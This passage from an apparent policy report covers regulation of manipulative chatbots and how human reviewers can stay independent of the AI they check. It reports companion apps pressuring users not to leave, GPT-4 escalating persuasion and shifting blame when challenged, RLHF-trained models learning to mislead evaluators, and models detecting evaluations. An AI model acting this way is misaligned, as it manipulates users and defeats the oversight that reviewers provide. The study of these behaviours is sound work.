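The comparison with cars is weaker in other ways. Five-star cars had a 23% lower proportion of serious injuries than two-star cars, but nobody has yet shown that a companion's test score predicts how its users fare. A car also stays much the same after it is sold, whereas a company can change a chatbot overnight, so a chatbot's rating would need to name the version tested and expire after an update. Most drivers want a safe car, but some users want a companion that begs them to stay. How the law uses the test results may therefore matter more than the star ratings.

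### An audit without the companies' help

Outsiders can already learn a lot about an app by using an ordinary account. For the AI Accountability Lab's *AI Companions* (2026), researchers at Trinity College Dublin surveyed 130 popular apps and chose five that let users customise a friend or partner: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. They signed up, used each app before and after subscribing, and read its legal terms.

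They recorded 276 dark patterns, 171 instances of human-like design, 55 of stereotyping or erotic content, and 39 performance problems, some in paid features. The companions expressed attachment soon after the first conversation. Later, when a user wanted to leave, they often expressed hurt or confusion and asked the user to justify leaving.

The counts show that these designs are common in the five apps, but not how often a user encounters each one. For example, a user sees a misleading sign-up button once, but the app may guilt-trip them every time they say goodbye. The lab also treats the presence of known manipulative designs as sufficient evidence of the designers' intent. That is reasonable for a levelling system that unlocks more "intimacy", because somebody had to build it, but less convincing for a hurt reply, which a language model can produce without anyone planning it.

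The findings about the apps' legal terms are easier to act on. Linky and Nomi claimed they could use personal data for "any purpose", and only Replika had clearly appointed the EU representative that data-protection law requires. The lab considers the privacy failings clear violations that regulators could pursue now. Italy's data-protection authority acted against Replika in 2023 and published a preliminary decision against Character.ai in July 2026, over similar problems.

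The lab wants the EU to classify companion apps as "high-risk" under the AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence. Companies would then have to assess the apps' impact, monitor the apps after release and report incidents. At present, nobody has to repeat the Dublin audit when an app changes.

### Tests of how AI affects thinking

The Centre for Future Generations, another European think tank, wants regulators to protect "cognitive integrity", the capacity to think and decide for oneself, free of engineered influence. Its 2026 project, *Governing AI for cognitive integrity*, proposes requiring safety evaluations of how AI systems affect people's thinking and behaviour and, over time, society. It also proposes giving independent evaluators and researchers access to data, partly to help them develop benchmarks for these evaluations.

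The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we turn to AI systems and why cognitive integrity is at stake* proposes that regulators show that a specific feature acts on an identified pathway to harm, rather than that a product caused a particular user's depression. Depression has many causes, so a company can nearly always dispute that its product caused a particular case. Under the think tank's proposal, regulators could intervene before users became ill.

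This standard would make it easier to intervene early, but a feature can affect such a pathway without doing measurable damage. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, relationship-seeking models increased attachment but had no detectable effect on people's emotional or social health. Evidence about a mechanism is probably enough to require a company to run a controlled test, but not enough on its own to justify a large fine.

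Monitoring is also difficult because only the platforms hold detailed records of the same people over long periods. The Centre for Future Generations' *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society* argues that social media companies withhold these records while telling courts that the published research is inconclusive. It calls for AI rules that guarantee researchers access from the start. That is a good argument for opening the records, although nobody can know in advance what they would show about chatbots.

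The project also addresses harm that cannot be seen in any single message. In its fictional example, a social media feed keeps showing 14-year-old Sophie posts about self-harm while an AI companion agrees with whatever she says. When she hurts herself, no authority is responsible for the whole sequence. The think tank proposes collective redress, which would let a group of users sue on population-level evidence when none of them can prove causation in their own case.

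Suppose a company withholds a feature from a random group of users, and 4% of them develop compulsive use, compared with 5% of users who have the feature. The feature caused only one in five of the cases among users who had it, so a compulsive user who sued alone would probably lose. Among a million users with the feature, it would still have caused about 10,000 extra cases. A court could base the total damages on those cases, but would have to divide the money among all 50,000 compulsive users because it couldn't tell which of them the feature had harmed.

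### A second trigger for testing models

The AI Act imposes extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) proposes two triggers, a model's capabilities and the harmful tendencies it shows in safety tests. The EU's Joint Research Centre published the study as an outside expert's opinion, not as Commission policy.

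Every general-purpose model would first undergo inexpensive capability tests and a check for manipulation, which might use conversations with simulated users. A weaker model that showed no warning signs and wasn't meant for a sensitive field would generally need no further testing. All other models would undergo more rigorous tests for specific risks. A panel of experts would set the thresholds, and Vanschoren suggests updating the tests about every six months. A bad result could put a model in the systemic-risk class, which brings closer testing and oversight.

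The second trigger would help because small models can be persuasive too. Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasive model was small enough to run on a laptop, but it relied on a separate reward model to choose its replies, so the tests would have to cover the whole system.

The tests for manipulation are also at an early stage. One of Vanschoren's examples, OpenAI's MakeMePay, measures whether one AI can persuade another to hand over money. A threshold based on simulated users would need checking against trials with people, since Gemini 3 Pro behaved differently with people than with simulated users.

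### Data that governments could collect

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) argues that governments should collect and link information on how people use AI and what happens to them. Companies that host models could report how much each industry uses the models. App developers could report what people use their products for and share anonymised chats from users who agree. Governments could also collect incident reports, either voluntary or required of companies by law.

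Linking incident reports to user numbers prevents simple mistakes. Suppose a country records 30 serious chatbot incidents among 10 million users one year and 45 among 20 million the next. A minister who saw only the incident reports might conclude that chatbots had become more dangerous, even though the rate had fallen from 3 incidents per million users to 2.25.

Stein and colleagues want each finding to lead to a response, such as a new safeguard or a change in the law. They cite the US Food and Drug Administration, which monitors medicines after approval and can add warnings or, in extreme cases, remove a drug from sale. They also warn that companies may look less hard for misuse if they have to report it.

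Confidential chats are the most useful of these data for studying sycophancy and over-reliance, and the hardest to collect fairly. If 1% of users are dependent on a chatbot, and they are half as likely as others to donate their chats, they will make up only about 0.5% of donors, and a government using those chats would underestimate dependence by half. Test accounts don't expose users' private conversations, because the tester writes the user's side. Regulators should therefore start with test accounts and request real conversations only for questions that test accounts can't answer.

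| Proposal | What it would measure | Who would do it | Data | What would follow from a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goutbeek | Flattery, crisis replies, pressure to stay | An independent body or the AI Office | Test conversations | A poor public rating and evidence for regulators |
| AI Accountability Lab | Dark patterns, human-like design, legal terms | Outside auditors, and companies if the apps become "high-risk" | Ordinary accounts and published policies | Enforcement of existing law |
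| Centre for Future Generations | Effects on thinking, behaviour and society | Evaluators with independent access | Records held by companies | Joint enforcement of existing laws, and collective lawsuits |
| Vanschoren | Models' capabilities and harmful tendencies | Not specified, but experts would set the thresholds | Benchmarks and simulated chats | Stricter duties for the model |
| Stein and colleagues | Use, incidents, sycophancy, over-reliance | Governments, with outside researchers | Company reports and donated chats | New safeguards or legislation |

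The ratings are the most practical place to start because they need no private data. But they can't show what happens to users over time, so they would work best alongside the data access that both the Centre for Future Generations and Stein and colleagues want.

None of the proposals can rely on settled methods. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) consulted about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) presents the results and divides monitoring into six categories. Two directly concern effects on people. "Human factors" covers whether a system is transparent to people and of high quality, and "large-scale impacts" covers whether it promotes human flourishing.

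Rao and colleagues list two problems that matter for persuasion: how to capture feedback loops between people and AI, and how to define measures of benefit to people. They also report that some models have detected when they were being evaluated, so public raters would need test conversations that resemble ordinary use. The document imposes no duties, but it shows why a law that only required companies to "monitor manipulation" would let each one choose a convenient measure.

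### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

EU law already targets deceptive advertising, fake accounts and manipulative design, as CETEP's *Democracy in AI Mediated Environments* (2026) points out. The broadest rule for chatbots is Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025. A regulator who wants to use its ban on manipulation has to establish four things:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
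2. These have the aim or the effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. The person makes a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A second ban covers systems that exploit people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their social or economic situation. This ban, too, applies only when the harm is significant. Fines for breaking either ban can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

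The fourth condition excludes most everyday manipulation. If Tom's bank served customers in Ireland, the deadline its chatbot invented would count as deceptive. But a small penalty for early withdrawal would probably not be significant harm, so the bank could cause a process harm without breaking Article 5.

Goutbeek expects the first condition to be difficult too, because proving "purposeful" manipulation means proving intent, and a chatbot may have learned to foster dependence without anyone programming it to. The Act partly addresses this by covering techniques that have the effect of distorting behaviour, and its introductory recitals explain that a company need not have intended the harm. A company could still argue that behaviour its model learned in training was not a "purposeful" technique.

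The law's recital on exploiting vulnerable people also includes harms that build up over time. A regulator could therefore use months of conversations as evidence, but would still have to obtain them and show that the chatbot caused the damage, rather than something else in the person's life.

The Act is weakest against political persuasion. Goutbeek notes that someone whom a chatbot persuades to vote for another party has not suffered significant harm, even if the chatbot is influencing millions of others. *Collective societal risks*, a study by Sweden's trade agency, Kommerskollegium, uses the term "cumulative collective societal risks" for such gradual effects on how people judge information and make choices. *Europe's AI Rulebook Leaves the Mind Exposed*, from Bocconi University's Institute for European Policymaking, also finds a gap across several EU laws.

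### The code for the largest models

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, covers some of that gap. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can use it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

Signatories must always assess four systemic risks from their most advanced models, one of which is harmful manipulation. The Code defines this as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers. It pays particular attention to long conversations in which people can't reasonably detect the influence. The main duties are these:

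- **Evaluation.** The company tests the model and decides whether the risk is acceptable by criteria it has set in advance, such as Google's critical capability levels.
- **Outside assessors.** Qualified independent evaluators also test the model. The company can skip this if the model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or if it searched for evaluators and found none who qualified.
- **Monitoring after release.** The company gathers evidence through methods such as user feedback, reporting channels and privacy-preserving analysis of conversations, and gives some outside evaluators free access to the model.
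- **Incident reports.** If a model is involved in serious harm to someone's physical or mental health, the company has to notify the AI Office, normally within 15 days, or within 10 if someone has died.

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act duties behind the Code. The Code doesn't prescribe a test for manipulation, so its effect depends largely on how companies and the AI Office interpret it. The AI Office convenes a taskforce of signatories to discuss how to apply the Code. The taskforce could usefully agree on a minimum test for manipulation, because companies now measure it in different ways and their published results are hard to compare.

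Goutbeek identifies two weaknesses. The definition focuses on people who use AI to manipulate others, and should state that it also covers a model that manipulates the person talking to it. The duties depend heavily on computing power, although people became intensely attached to chatbots before today's largest models existed. A third weakness is that the Code covers models rather than apps. A company that makes a companion app can instruct a model that passed its tests to plead with users who leave, and the company has no duties under the Code itself.

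### Audits and researcher access for large platforms

The Digital Services Act (DSA) sets stricter monitoring duties for online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess and reduce the risks their systems pose to mental wellbeing and civic debate, and pay for independent audits. They must also give approved researchers access to data that the public can't see.

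In practice, outside scrutiny has been limited. The Centre for Future Generations reports that platforms downplayed risks in their first assessments and avoided discussing how specific features contribute to harm. Auditors check how a company carried out its assessment but don't evaluate the risks, so a company with a harmful product can pass if it documents its process well. Researcher access has been slow and contested. But in February 2026 the Commission reached preliminary findings against TikTok over addictive design, which the Centre describes as the first use of these duties to protect mental health.

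The DSA may not apply to chatbots, because its strictest rules concern services that pass on other people's content, and a standalone chatbot generates its own. OpenAI reported 120.4 million average monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature in October 2025, and in April 2026 the Commission was still assessing whether to treat it as a very large search engine. Goutbeek warns that even if the Commission did so, the duties would cover search but not the conversations in which people confide. The simplest improvement would be to extend researcher access to chatbots with comparable numbers of users, however the law classifies them.

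Governments and companies also object to such enforcement on grounds of free expression. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *Cognitive integrity is the next frontier in AI governance*, the Trump administration has sanctioned European officials over content moderation and the DSA. At the 2022 inquest into the death of 14-year-old Molly Russell, Meta's head of health and wellbeing said the material recommended to her was safe because people should be able to express themselves. Platforms had recommended more than 2,100 items about depression, self-harm and suicide to her in her last six months.

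The think tank replies that the argument over removing posts distracts from the design that pushes them at people. A regulator can restrict auto-play without judging any video. Design and content are harder to separate in chatbots because a chatbot's design produces its words. A rule about how a chatbot may argue over immigration would let a government control political speech, and courts should be wary of it. It is much easier to defend a rule against pressuring users to stay after they say goodbye, because that rule favours no opinion.

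US courts have not settled how far the Constitution protects a chatbot's output. In May 2025, a federal judge declined to rule, at an early stage of the lawsuit over the death of Sewell Setzer III, that a Character.AI chatbot's words were protected speech. Setzer, who was 14, had spent months talking to the chatbot.

### Labels and the US chatbot laws

The most common legal requirement is that a chatbot tells people it is an AI. Article 50 of the AI Act requires this unless it is already obvious that the chatbot is an AI. The five companion apps in the Dublin audit showed the same unchanging notice at sign-up and at the bottom of the chat. The AI Accountability Lab doubts this helps much over months of use, because people stop noticing it. The lab suggests warnings that appear after a certain time or when messages become more intense.

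Even a label that people notice may not protect them from persuasion. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. They told some participants that an AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. More than 90% of those who saw a label believed it. The messages moved people's views by almost 10 percentage points on average, and the labels did not significantly change that shift or how accurate people thought the message was.

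That experiment tested single messages, so it doesn't show whether reminders help in a long conversation. Tomaino's experiments suggest that reminders could make people easier to persuade on matters of opinion, since people argued back less when they thought they were talking to an AI. Labels are still worth having because people are entitled to know whether a friend or a machine is writing to them, but lawmakers shouldn't treat them as a safeguard against persuasion.

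US states have relied heavily on reminders. New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, requires apps to tell users at the start of an interaction, and at least every three hours while it continues, that they are not talking to a human. Companies must also have a protocol for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have such a protocol and publish it. Every three hours, they must also remind users known to be minors to take a break.

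Goutbeek cites an average of 93 minutes a day for Character.AI users, so a typical user would never see the three-hour reminder. An early version of SB 243 would have required companies to take steps against unpredictable rewards and other encouragement to use a chatbot more, but legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed. The final law lets users sue if a violation injures them. From July 2027, companies must also report each year to a state office on how often they referred users to crisis services. Those reports will cover suicide prevention but won't show how often a companion pressured someone to stay.

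The federal government can compel companies to disclose more. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they make money from engagement with companion chatbots and how they monitor the chatbots for harm. Such orders can cover internal tests that no outsider could reproduce. But they depend on an agency choosing to act, and they don't give the public regular measurements.

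### A companion app that resists a goodbye

Suppose Ana, an adult in Lisbon, tells her companion app that she is going to bed. It replies, "Please don't leave, I need you", and asks what she has to do that is more important. It does this most nights. The company behind the app is based in the US, has two million users in the EU, and runs the app on another developer's large model.

| Rule | Does it apply? | What a regulator would have to show |
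|---|---|---|
| EU consumer law on aggressive practices | Probably | That the pressure significantly impairs users' freedom to choose, and is likely to make them stay or pay when they otherwise wouldn't |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Possibly | A manipulative technique, a distorted decision and significant harm |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Yes, but only to disclosure | That the app doesn't make clear it is an AI |
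| Code of Practice | Only to the model's developer, if it signed | A systemic risk from the model itself |
| DSA duties for very large platforms | No | The app has too few users |
| EU data-protection law | Yes, but only to the use of her data | Missing information, or no valid legal basis for using her chats |

If Ana lived in California, SB 243 would apply to the app, but it has no rule about goodbyes.

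EU consumer law is the best fit because it doesn't require significant harm. It bans harassment and undue influence likely to change a consumer's decision, and the European Commission's guidance counts continuing to use a service as such a decision. Consumer authorities can make test purchases under a cover identity, so they could collect the first evidence without asking the company or reading anyone's private chats.

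The testers might open accounts in Portuguese, say goodbye 200 times and have people label the replies. If 31% of the replies were manipulative, as De Freitas and colleagues found for Replika, the 95% confidence interval would be about 25% to 37%, which would establish a pattern rather than an occasional lapse. The testers should include accounts with weeks of history, because the app may treat a new user differently from someone like Ana.

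The authority would next demand the company's system prompt, its retention targets and the results of any experiments comparing different replies. An instruction to keep users talking would make the case much easier to prove. Without one, the reward signals used in training might still show that the company had favoured replies that prolonged sessions. Usage logs could show whether people stayed longer after a plea than after a neutral goodbye. That comparison would be fair only if the kind of reply didn't depend on the user, so a randomised test would be better evidence.

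A case under Article 5 would need much more. In the experiment with the companion Jessie, a plea like the one Ana received kept people about 26 seconds longer than a neutral goodbye. At twice a day, Ana would lose about five hours a year, which a regulator could not easily call significant harm. The regulator would have to show that something worse, such as lost sleep, money spent under pressure or growing dependence, was more common among users who received the pleas than among similar users who didn't.

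Even the consumer case could take years. Goutbeek reports that the Commission's review found consumer law unclear or ineffective against dark patterns and addictive design. The company could argue that Ana chose an affectionate companion, that she could close the app at any time, and that a few seconds' delay doesn't impair anyone's freedom.

Goutbeek would use the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law the Commission was expected to propose in late 2026, to ban guilt-inducing replies to a goodbye outright. The ban would need a clear boundary, since "Sleep well, talk tomorrow" also invites Ana back. A workable boundary would allow a companion to be warm but not to blame the user, claim to suffer or demand a reason for leaving. A regulator could then make most of its case from the 200 test conversations.

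## Keeping human reviewers independent of the AI they check

A regulator can test a chatbot with 200 scripted goodbyes, but it can't check every decision the chatbot influences. Organisations usually have an employee check those decisions. At Tom's bank, an adviser signs off each new fixed account after reading the chatbot's summary. If she doubts the summary, the quickest check is to ask the chatbot, which then produces arguments supporting its own summary.

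### What GPT-4 did when consultants challenged it

Randazzo, Kellogg and colleagues studied this situation at the Boston Consulting Group in *GenAI as a Power Persuader*. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, an article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, describes what they did. They followed 72 consultants who used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. They logged 4,339 prompts, many of which asked GPT-4 to clarify or justify a suggestion, and classified the persuasive tactics in its replies. When a consultant kept pushing, the replies escalated:

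1. GPT-4 repeated its conclusion with more statistics and analysis. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?*, the consultants hadn't requested this material, and there was enough of it to overwhelm them.
2. It apologised, flattered the consultant and promised effort and transparency, but kept its conclusion.
3. It widened its range of appeals, making claims about its credibility, reinforcing its logic and building rapport.

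Some of the apologies shifted the blame. One reply apologised for the confusion and then added that "it seems you did not provide any financial data".

The researchers conclude that checking the AI set off the persuasion, so keeping a human in the loop is not enough. Lifshitz, one of the researchers, calls the entire human-in-the-loop architecture "compromised".

That is more than the evidence supports. The researchers classified tactics, which measures propensity. They would have needed a comparison group whose challenges received plain, neutral answers to measure efficacy. Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on learning and technology, objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and that the task may not have a correct answer. If it doesn't, GPT-4 was sometimes defending a reasonable choice when it seemed stubborn. Accounts of the study also differ on its size. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating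 Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives 244 consultants, and the 72 may be the ones who tried to check GPT-4's work.

A newer model might instead be sycophantic and abandon a correct answer as soon as the reviewer objects. Because a model may defend a wrong answer or give up a correct one, its reaction to a challenge is poor evidence of whether it was right.

### Models trained on human approval

A better test of oversight is how often people approve wrong answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this before and after training models to win approval. In one task, a model answered a two-choice question about a long text and argued for its answer, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes with the text to decide whether the answer was right. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to judge a model's program and could run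 their own tests on it. The training barely changed how often the models were right, but people approved many more of their wrong answers.

| Task and training signal | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

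After training, the models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. Their programs were harder to read but still passed the few simple tests people tried. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

A fault in the training might explain why the model learned to mislead people. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, a critique by Fluri, Chandna and Carroll in ICLR Blogposts, found that the reward models in the question task never saw the text the questions were about. The model in training saw so little of it that more than 85% of the questions were unanswerable. It therefore had almost no way to learn to answer correctly and could only learn to sound correct. When the critics repeated one of the three set-ups with the full text and a newer model, accuracy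 rose from 49% to 72% and the problem disappeared, but they did not repeat the human study.

Wen's team defends the design in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They say that many developers cut long texts short, and that hiding the text from the reward model imitates a reviewer who has no time to read it.

The study is therefore weak evidence about ordinary training, but a useful warning for organisations that train their AI on reviewers' decisions. Suppose Tom's bank retrains its chatbot on the summaries that advisers approve, and the advisers see only the summaries. The chatbot would then learn to write summaries that satisfy someone who can't see the customer's messages.

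### Automation bias

Reviewers can also go wrong when the AI makes no argument. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that automation bias produces. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, for example if the adviser approves an account because the summary wrongly recommends it. They make errors of omission when they miss a problem the system didn't flag, for example if the adviser never asks about Tom's car because the summary doesn't mention it.

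Wrong suggestions from an AI system can mislead experts too. In September 2025, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, published a paper on human oversight, *TechDispatch #2/2025*. It cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When a suggestion was wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience.

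The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in a labelling task. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI. A bank adds to this bias if it lets advisers approve an account with one click but makes them fill in a form to refuse it.

### What Article 14 requires and when oversight works

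Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or assess a person's creditworthiness, so the article would probably cover an AI system that helped decide whether to lend Tom money, but not one that sold him a savings account. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

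Knowing that an AI makes mistakes may not help people much in catching them. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told 192 people that an AI model was right most of the time but not always. Each person answered four hard two-choice questions about law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language, and could question the model, GPT-3.5, before giving a final answer. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's own answer was wrong on exactly one. On average, talking to the model raised the probability people gave to its answer from 53% to 81%. People got 71% of the questions right, fewer than the 75% the model got right alone. On the question the model had got wrong, only 72 of the 192 people answered correctly, and in 20 of those cases the model had argued for the right answer during the chat.

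The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from a 2024 paper by Sterz and colleagues. They cover more than the reviewer's state of mind, and each depends partly on the employer.

| Condition | What it would mean at Tom's bank |
|---|---|
| The reviewer has the means to intervene | The adviser can stop an account before it opens |
| The reviewer has the relevant information | She can read Tom's messages, including the one about his car |
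| The reviewer is free to override the system | Her manager doesn't penalise refusals |
| The reviewer's intentions fit the role | She earns no bonus for each account she approves |

The EDPS also warns against using reviewers to excuse a defective system, or blaming them for errors that the system's design made hard to catch. Article 14 sets no minimum for how many errors a reviewer must catch, so an employer can have a procedure that looks compliant but catches few. The design choices below help the reviewer's judgement affect the outcome, and are listed in roughly the order the adviser would meet them.

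### Record a judgement before seeing the AI's

The adviser could read Tom's messages and the account terms, then write down whether she would approve the account and why, before opening the chatbot's summary. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people over-relied on an AI less when they were asked to decide before seeing its recommendation. EDPS suggests the same for work that isn't urgent, partly because the recorded judgements help to reveal automation bias. If advisers often change their minds to match the chatbot, the bank can check how many of those changes were improvements.

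People can form their own answer first and still defer to an AI that is wrong. Many did in Recchia and colleagues' experiment, where everyone guessed before talking to the model. The experiment can't show whether guessing first helped, because it had no comparison group that skipped the guess.

Deferring was also often sensible, since people's first guesses were right only 55% of the time. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier, more optimistic study of people checking AI answers, and found that its success probably came partly from people who knew things the model didn't. An independent judgement is most useful when the reviewer has such knowledge. The adviser, for example, may know from experience that customers with old cars need their savings, but she has little to add to a calculation of interest.

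Reviewers can still benefit from an AI's help when they form their own opinion before seeing the AI's. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses compared with conventional resources, whether it gave the first opinion or the second. The main drawback is the extra time, because the reviewer has to do much of the task herself before the AI can save her any work.

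### Check facts outside the chat

Walsh's article advises companies to have employees check facts outside the chat. Links to sources are an easy way to encourage this, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that few people inspect the evidence behind them. Putting the evidence on the reviewer's screen is probably better.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared ways of helping people judge whether an AI's answers were true. Some people had only the source document, some also had passages retrieved from it, and others had an explanation written by a language model. Both aids made people faster without reducing their overall accuracy. But the passages made them rely on the AI less, while the explanation made them rely on it more and catch fewer of its errors. For answers that combined several pieces of information, accuracy was slightly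 lower with either aid than with the document alone, so a reviewer still needs the full record for complicated cases.

Looking things up can also strengthen a mistaken belief. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, people became more confident in an AI's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. Someone who starts from the AI's answer may search mainly for evidence that supports it. The adviser would learn little by confirming that the interest rate in the summary is correct. She should look for anything Tom said that counts against opening the account. If that takes three minutes per summary and she handles 40 summaries a day, she will spend two hours a day on it.

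### Limit the AI's case and include the other side

AI lost its lead over expert debaters when researchers limited its speed and length, so limiting the length of its arguments should help reviewers too. A limit also removes a misleading sign of quality. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators tended to credit dense answers with many references, whether or not the references were credible or relevant. If the bank limited each summary to 100 words and three claims, the adviser could check every claim.

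A short argument can still mislead if it presents only one side. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high-school graduates to judge an AI's answers to exam problems in maths, physics and chemistry. Most participants could not solve the problems themselves, and half of the AI's answers were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. The researchers randomly assigned them to see different material with the answer.

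| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

People who saw both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers. But each group had only 25 people, who together made about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so even the 11-point gap between the last two rows could be chance. The model's full reasoning made people accept more right answers and no more wrong ones, so the table doesn't support Palod and colleagues' description of it as persuasive but not informative.

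Recchia and colleagues found something similar when they showed half of their participants arguments for both answers. These people did better on the questions the model got wrong, but not significantly better overall.

Other research is mixed on whether explanations help. EDPS cites a study of 220 clinicians, who chose antidepressants less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. By contrast, in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answering questions from the LSAT, a US law-school entrance exam, did best with explanations from a language model. They got 72.5% right, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only the AI's answer. They recovered from only 47.5% of the AI's errors, but that was more than with any other kind of support.

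The difference may be due to how easy the explanations were to check. LSAT questions contain the information needed to test an argument, but a clinician can't confirm from an explanation alone that a drug will suit a patient. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking an answer is easier than working it out, which supports this interpretation.

A limit also has drawbacks. A 100-word summary may leave out an important detail, and a chatbot asked for counterarguments can give weak ones. The adviser should be able to open the longer version after recording her own view.

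### Add a second reviewer

A colleague who has not talked to the chatbot can't have been worn down by it. For critical decisions, the EDPS recommends a second reviewer, who can either confirm or challenge the first reviewer's decision, or judge the case separately, with neither knowing what the other decided. Separate judgements protect better against persuasion, because a colleague who reads the first reviewer's reasons may be reading arguments that came from the chatbot.

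Suppose two reviewers each miss 15% of errors. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss only about 2% of errors (0.15 × 0.15). But some errors are hard for everyone to see, and if both reviewers read the same misleading summary, they may do little better than one person.

Having two people review each case separately takes roughly double the staff time and requires a procedure for settling disagreements. Few banks would do this for a small savings account. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watchlist, Article 14 of the EU AI Act generally requires at least two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

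### Add an AI critic, but test it on the AI's own errors

An AI critic is cheaper than a second person. Walsh's article recommends "judge agents", language models that criticise another model's output and raise counterpoints. Their main weakness is that they may share the errors of the AI they check, especially if both are built on the same model. If reviewers miss 15 errors in every 100, a critic that finds 80% of those lets three through, while one that shares the chatbot's errors and finds only 20% lets twelve through. The bank should test the critic on mistakes the chatbot has actually made, because an AI judge can do well on clear examples and badly on difficult ones.

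A critic can also object too often. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) analysed 4,551 judgements by AI overseers on compliance tasks. Detailed records of how the work was done led some overseers to confidently reject correct work, though the records didn't make them miss errors. False alarms waste reviewers' time, and *Trusting the Tool* notes that they often lead people to stop using an aid. The critic should point to a specific fact that the adviser can check, such as Tom's message about his car, rather than give her another verdict to defer to.

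### Give reviewers time and authority to refuse

None of these measures helps if reviewers can't reject the AI's output in practice. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers had the authority to change the result, but EDPS reports that they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to intervene. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes.

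Targets can prevent proper human review, just as a prohibition can. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data, employees were supposed to review automated debt notices. Many processed them without a proper review because managers prioritized the number of notices over their accuracy.

Reviewers may also share their employer's priorities without being told to. The EU's Joint Research Centre ran experiments on hiring and lending decisions with 1,400 professionals. According to the EDPS, the professionals were no more likely to follow recommendations from a fair AI system than from a biased one, and tended to put the company's interests first. An adviser at Tom's bank could have plenty of time and still approve an unsuitable account because the bank wants to sell it.

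Giving reviewers the authority to refuse the AI's recommendations slows the employer's decisions and reduces its control. Reviewers who feel free to refuse will sometimes reject good recommendations, and the bank will lose sales. The bank can limit these losses by asking reviewers for a short reason whenever they approve or refuse, and by having someone outside the sales team examine a sample of both kinds of decision.

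### Measuring a reviewer with planted errors

An employer can't judge oversight by how often reviewers agree with the AI. EDPS cites an audit of Viogén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. Officers may have deferred to the system, or it may usually have been right. To tell which, an employer needs cases where it knows the system is wrong.

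Airport security has a method for this. Software called Threat Image Projection inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable times, then tells the screener whether they caught or missed each one. The bank could do the same with summaries about invented customers:

1. Testers write cases in which the right decision is to refuse, and have the chatbot argue for approval. A misplaced decimal point would be too easy, so some summaries should leave out an important fact.
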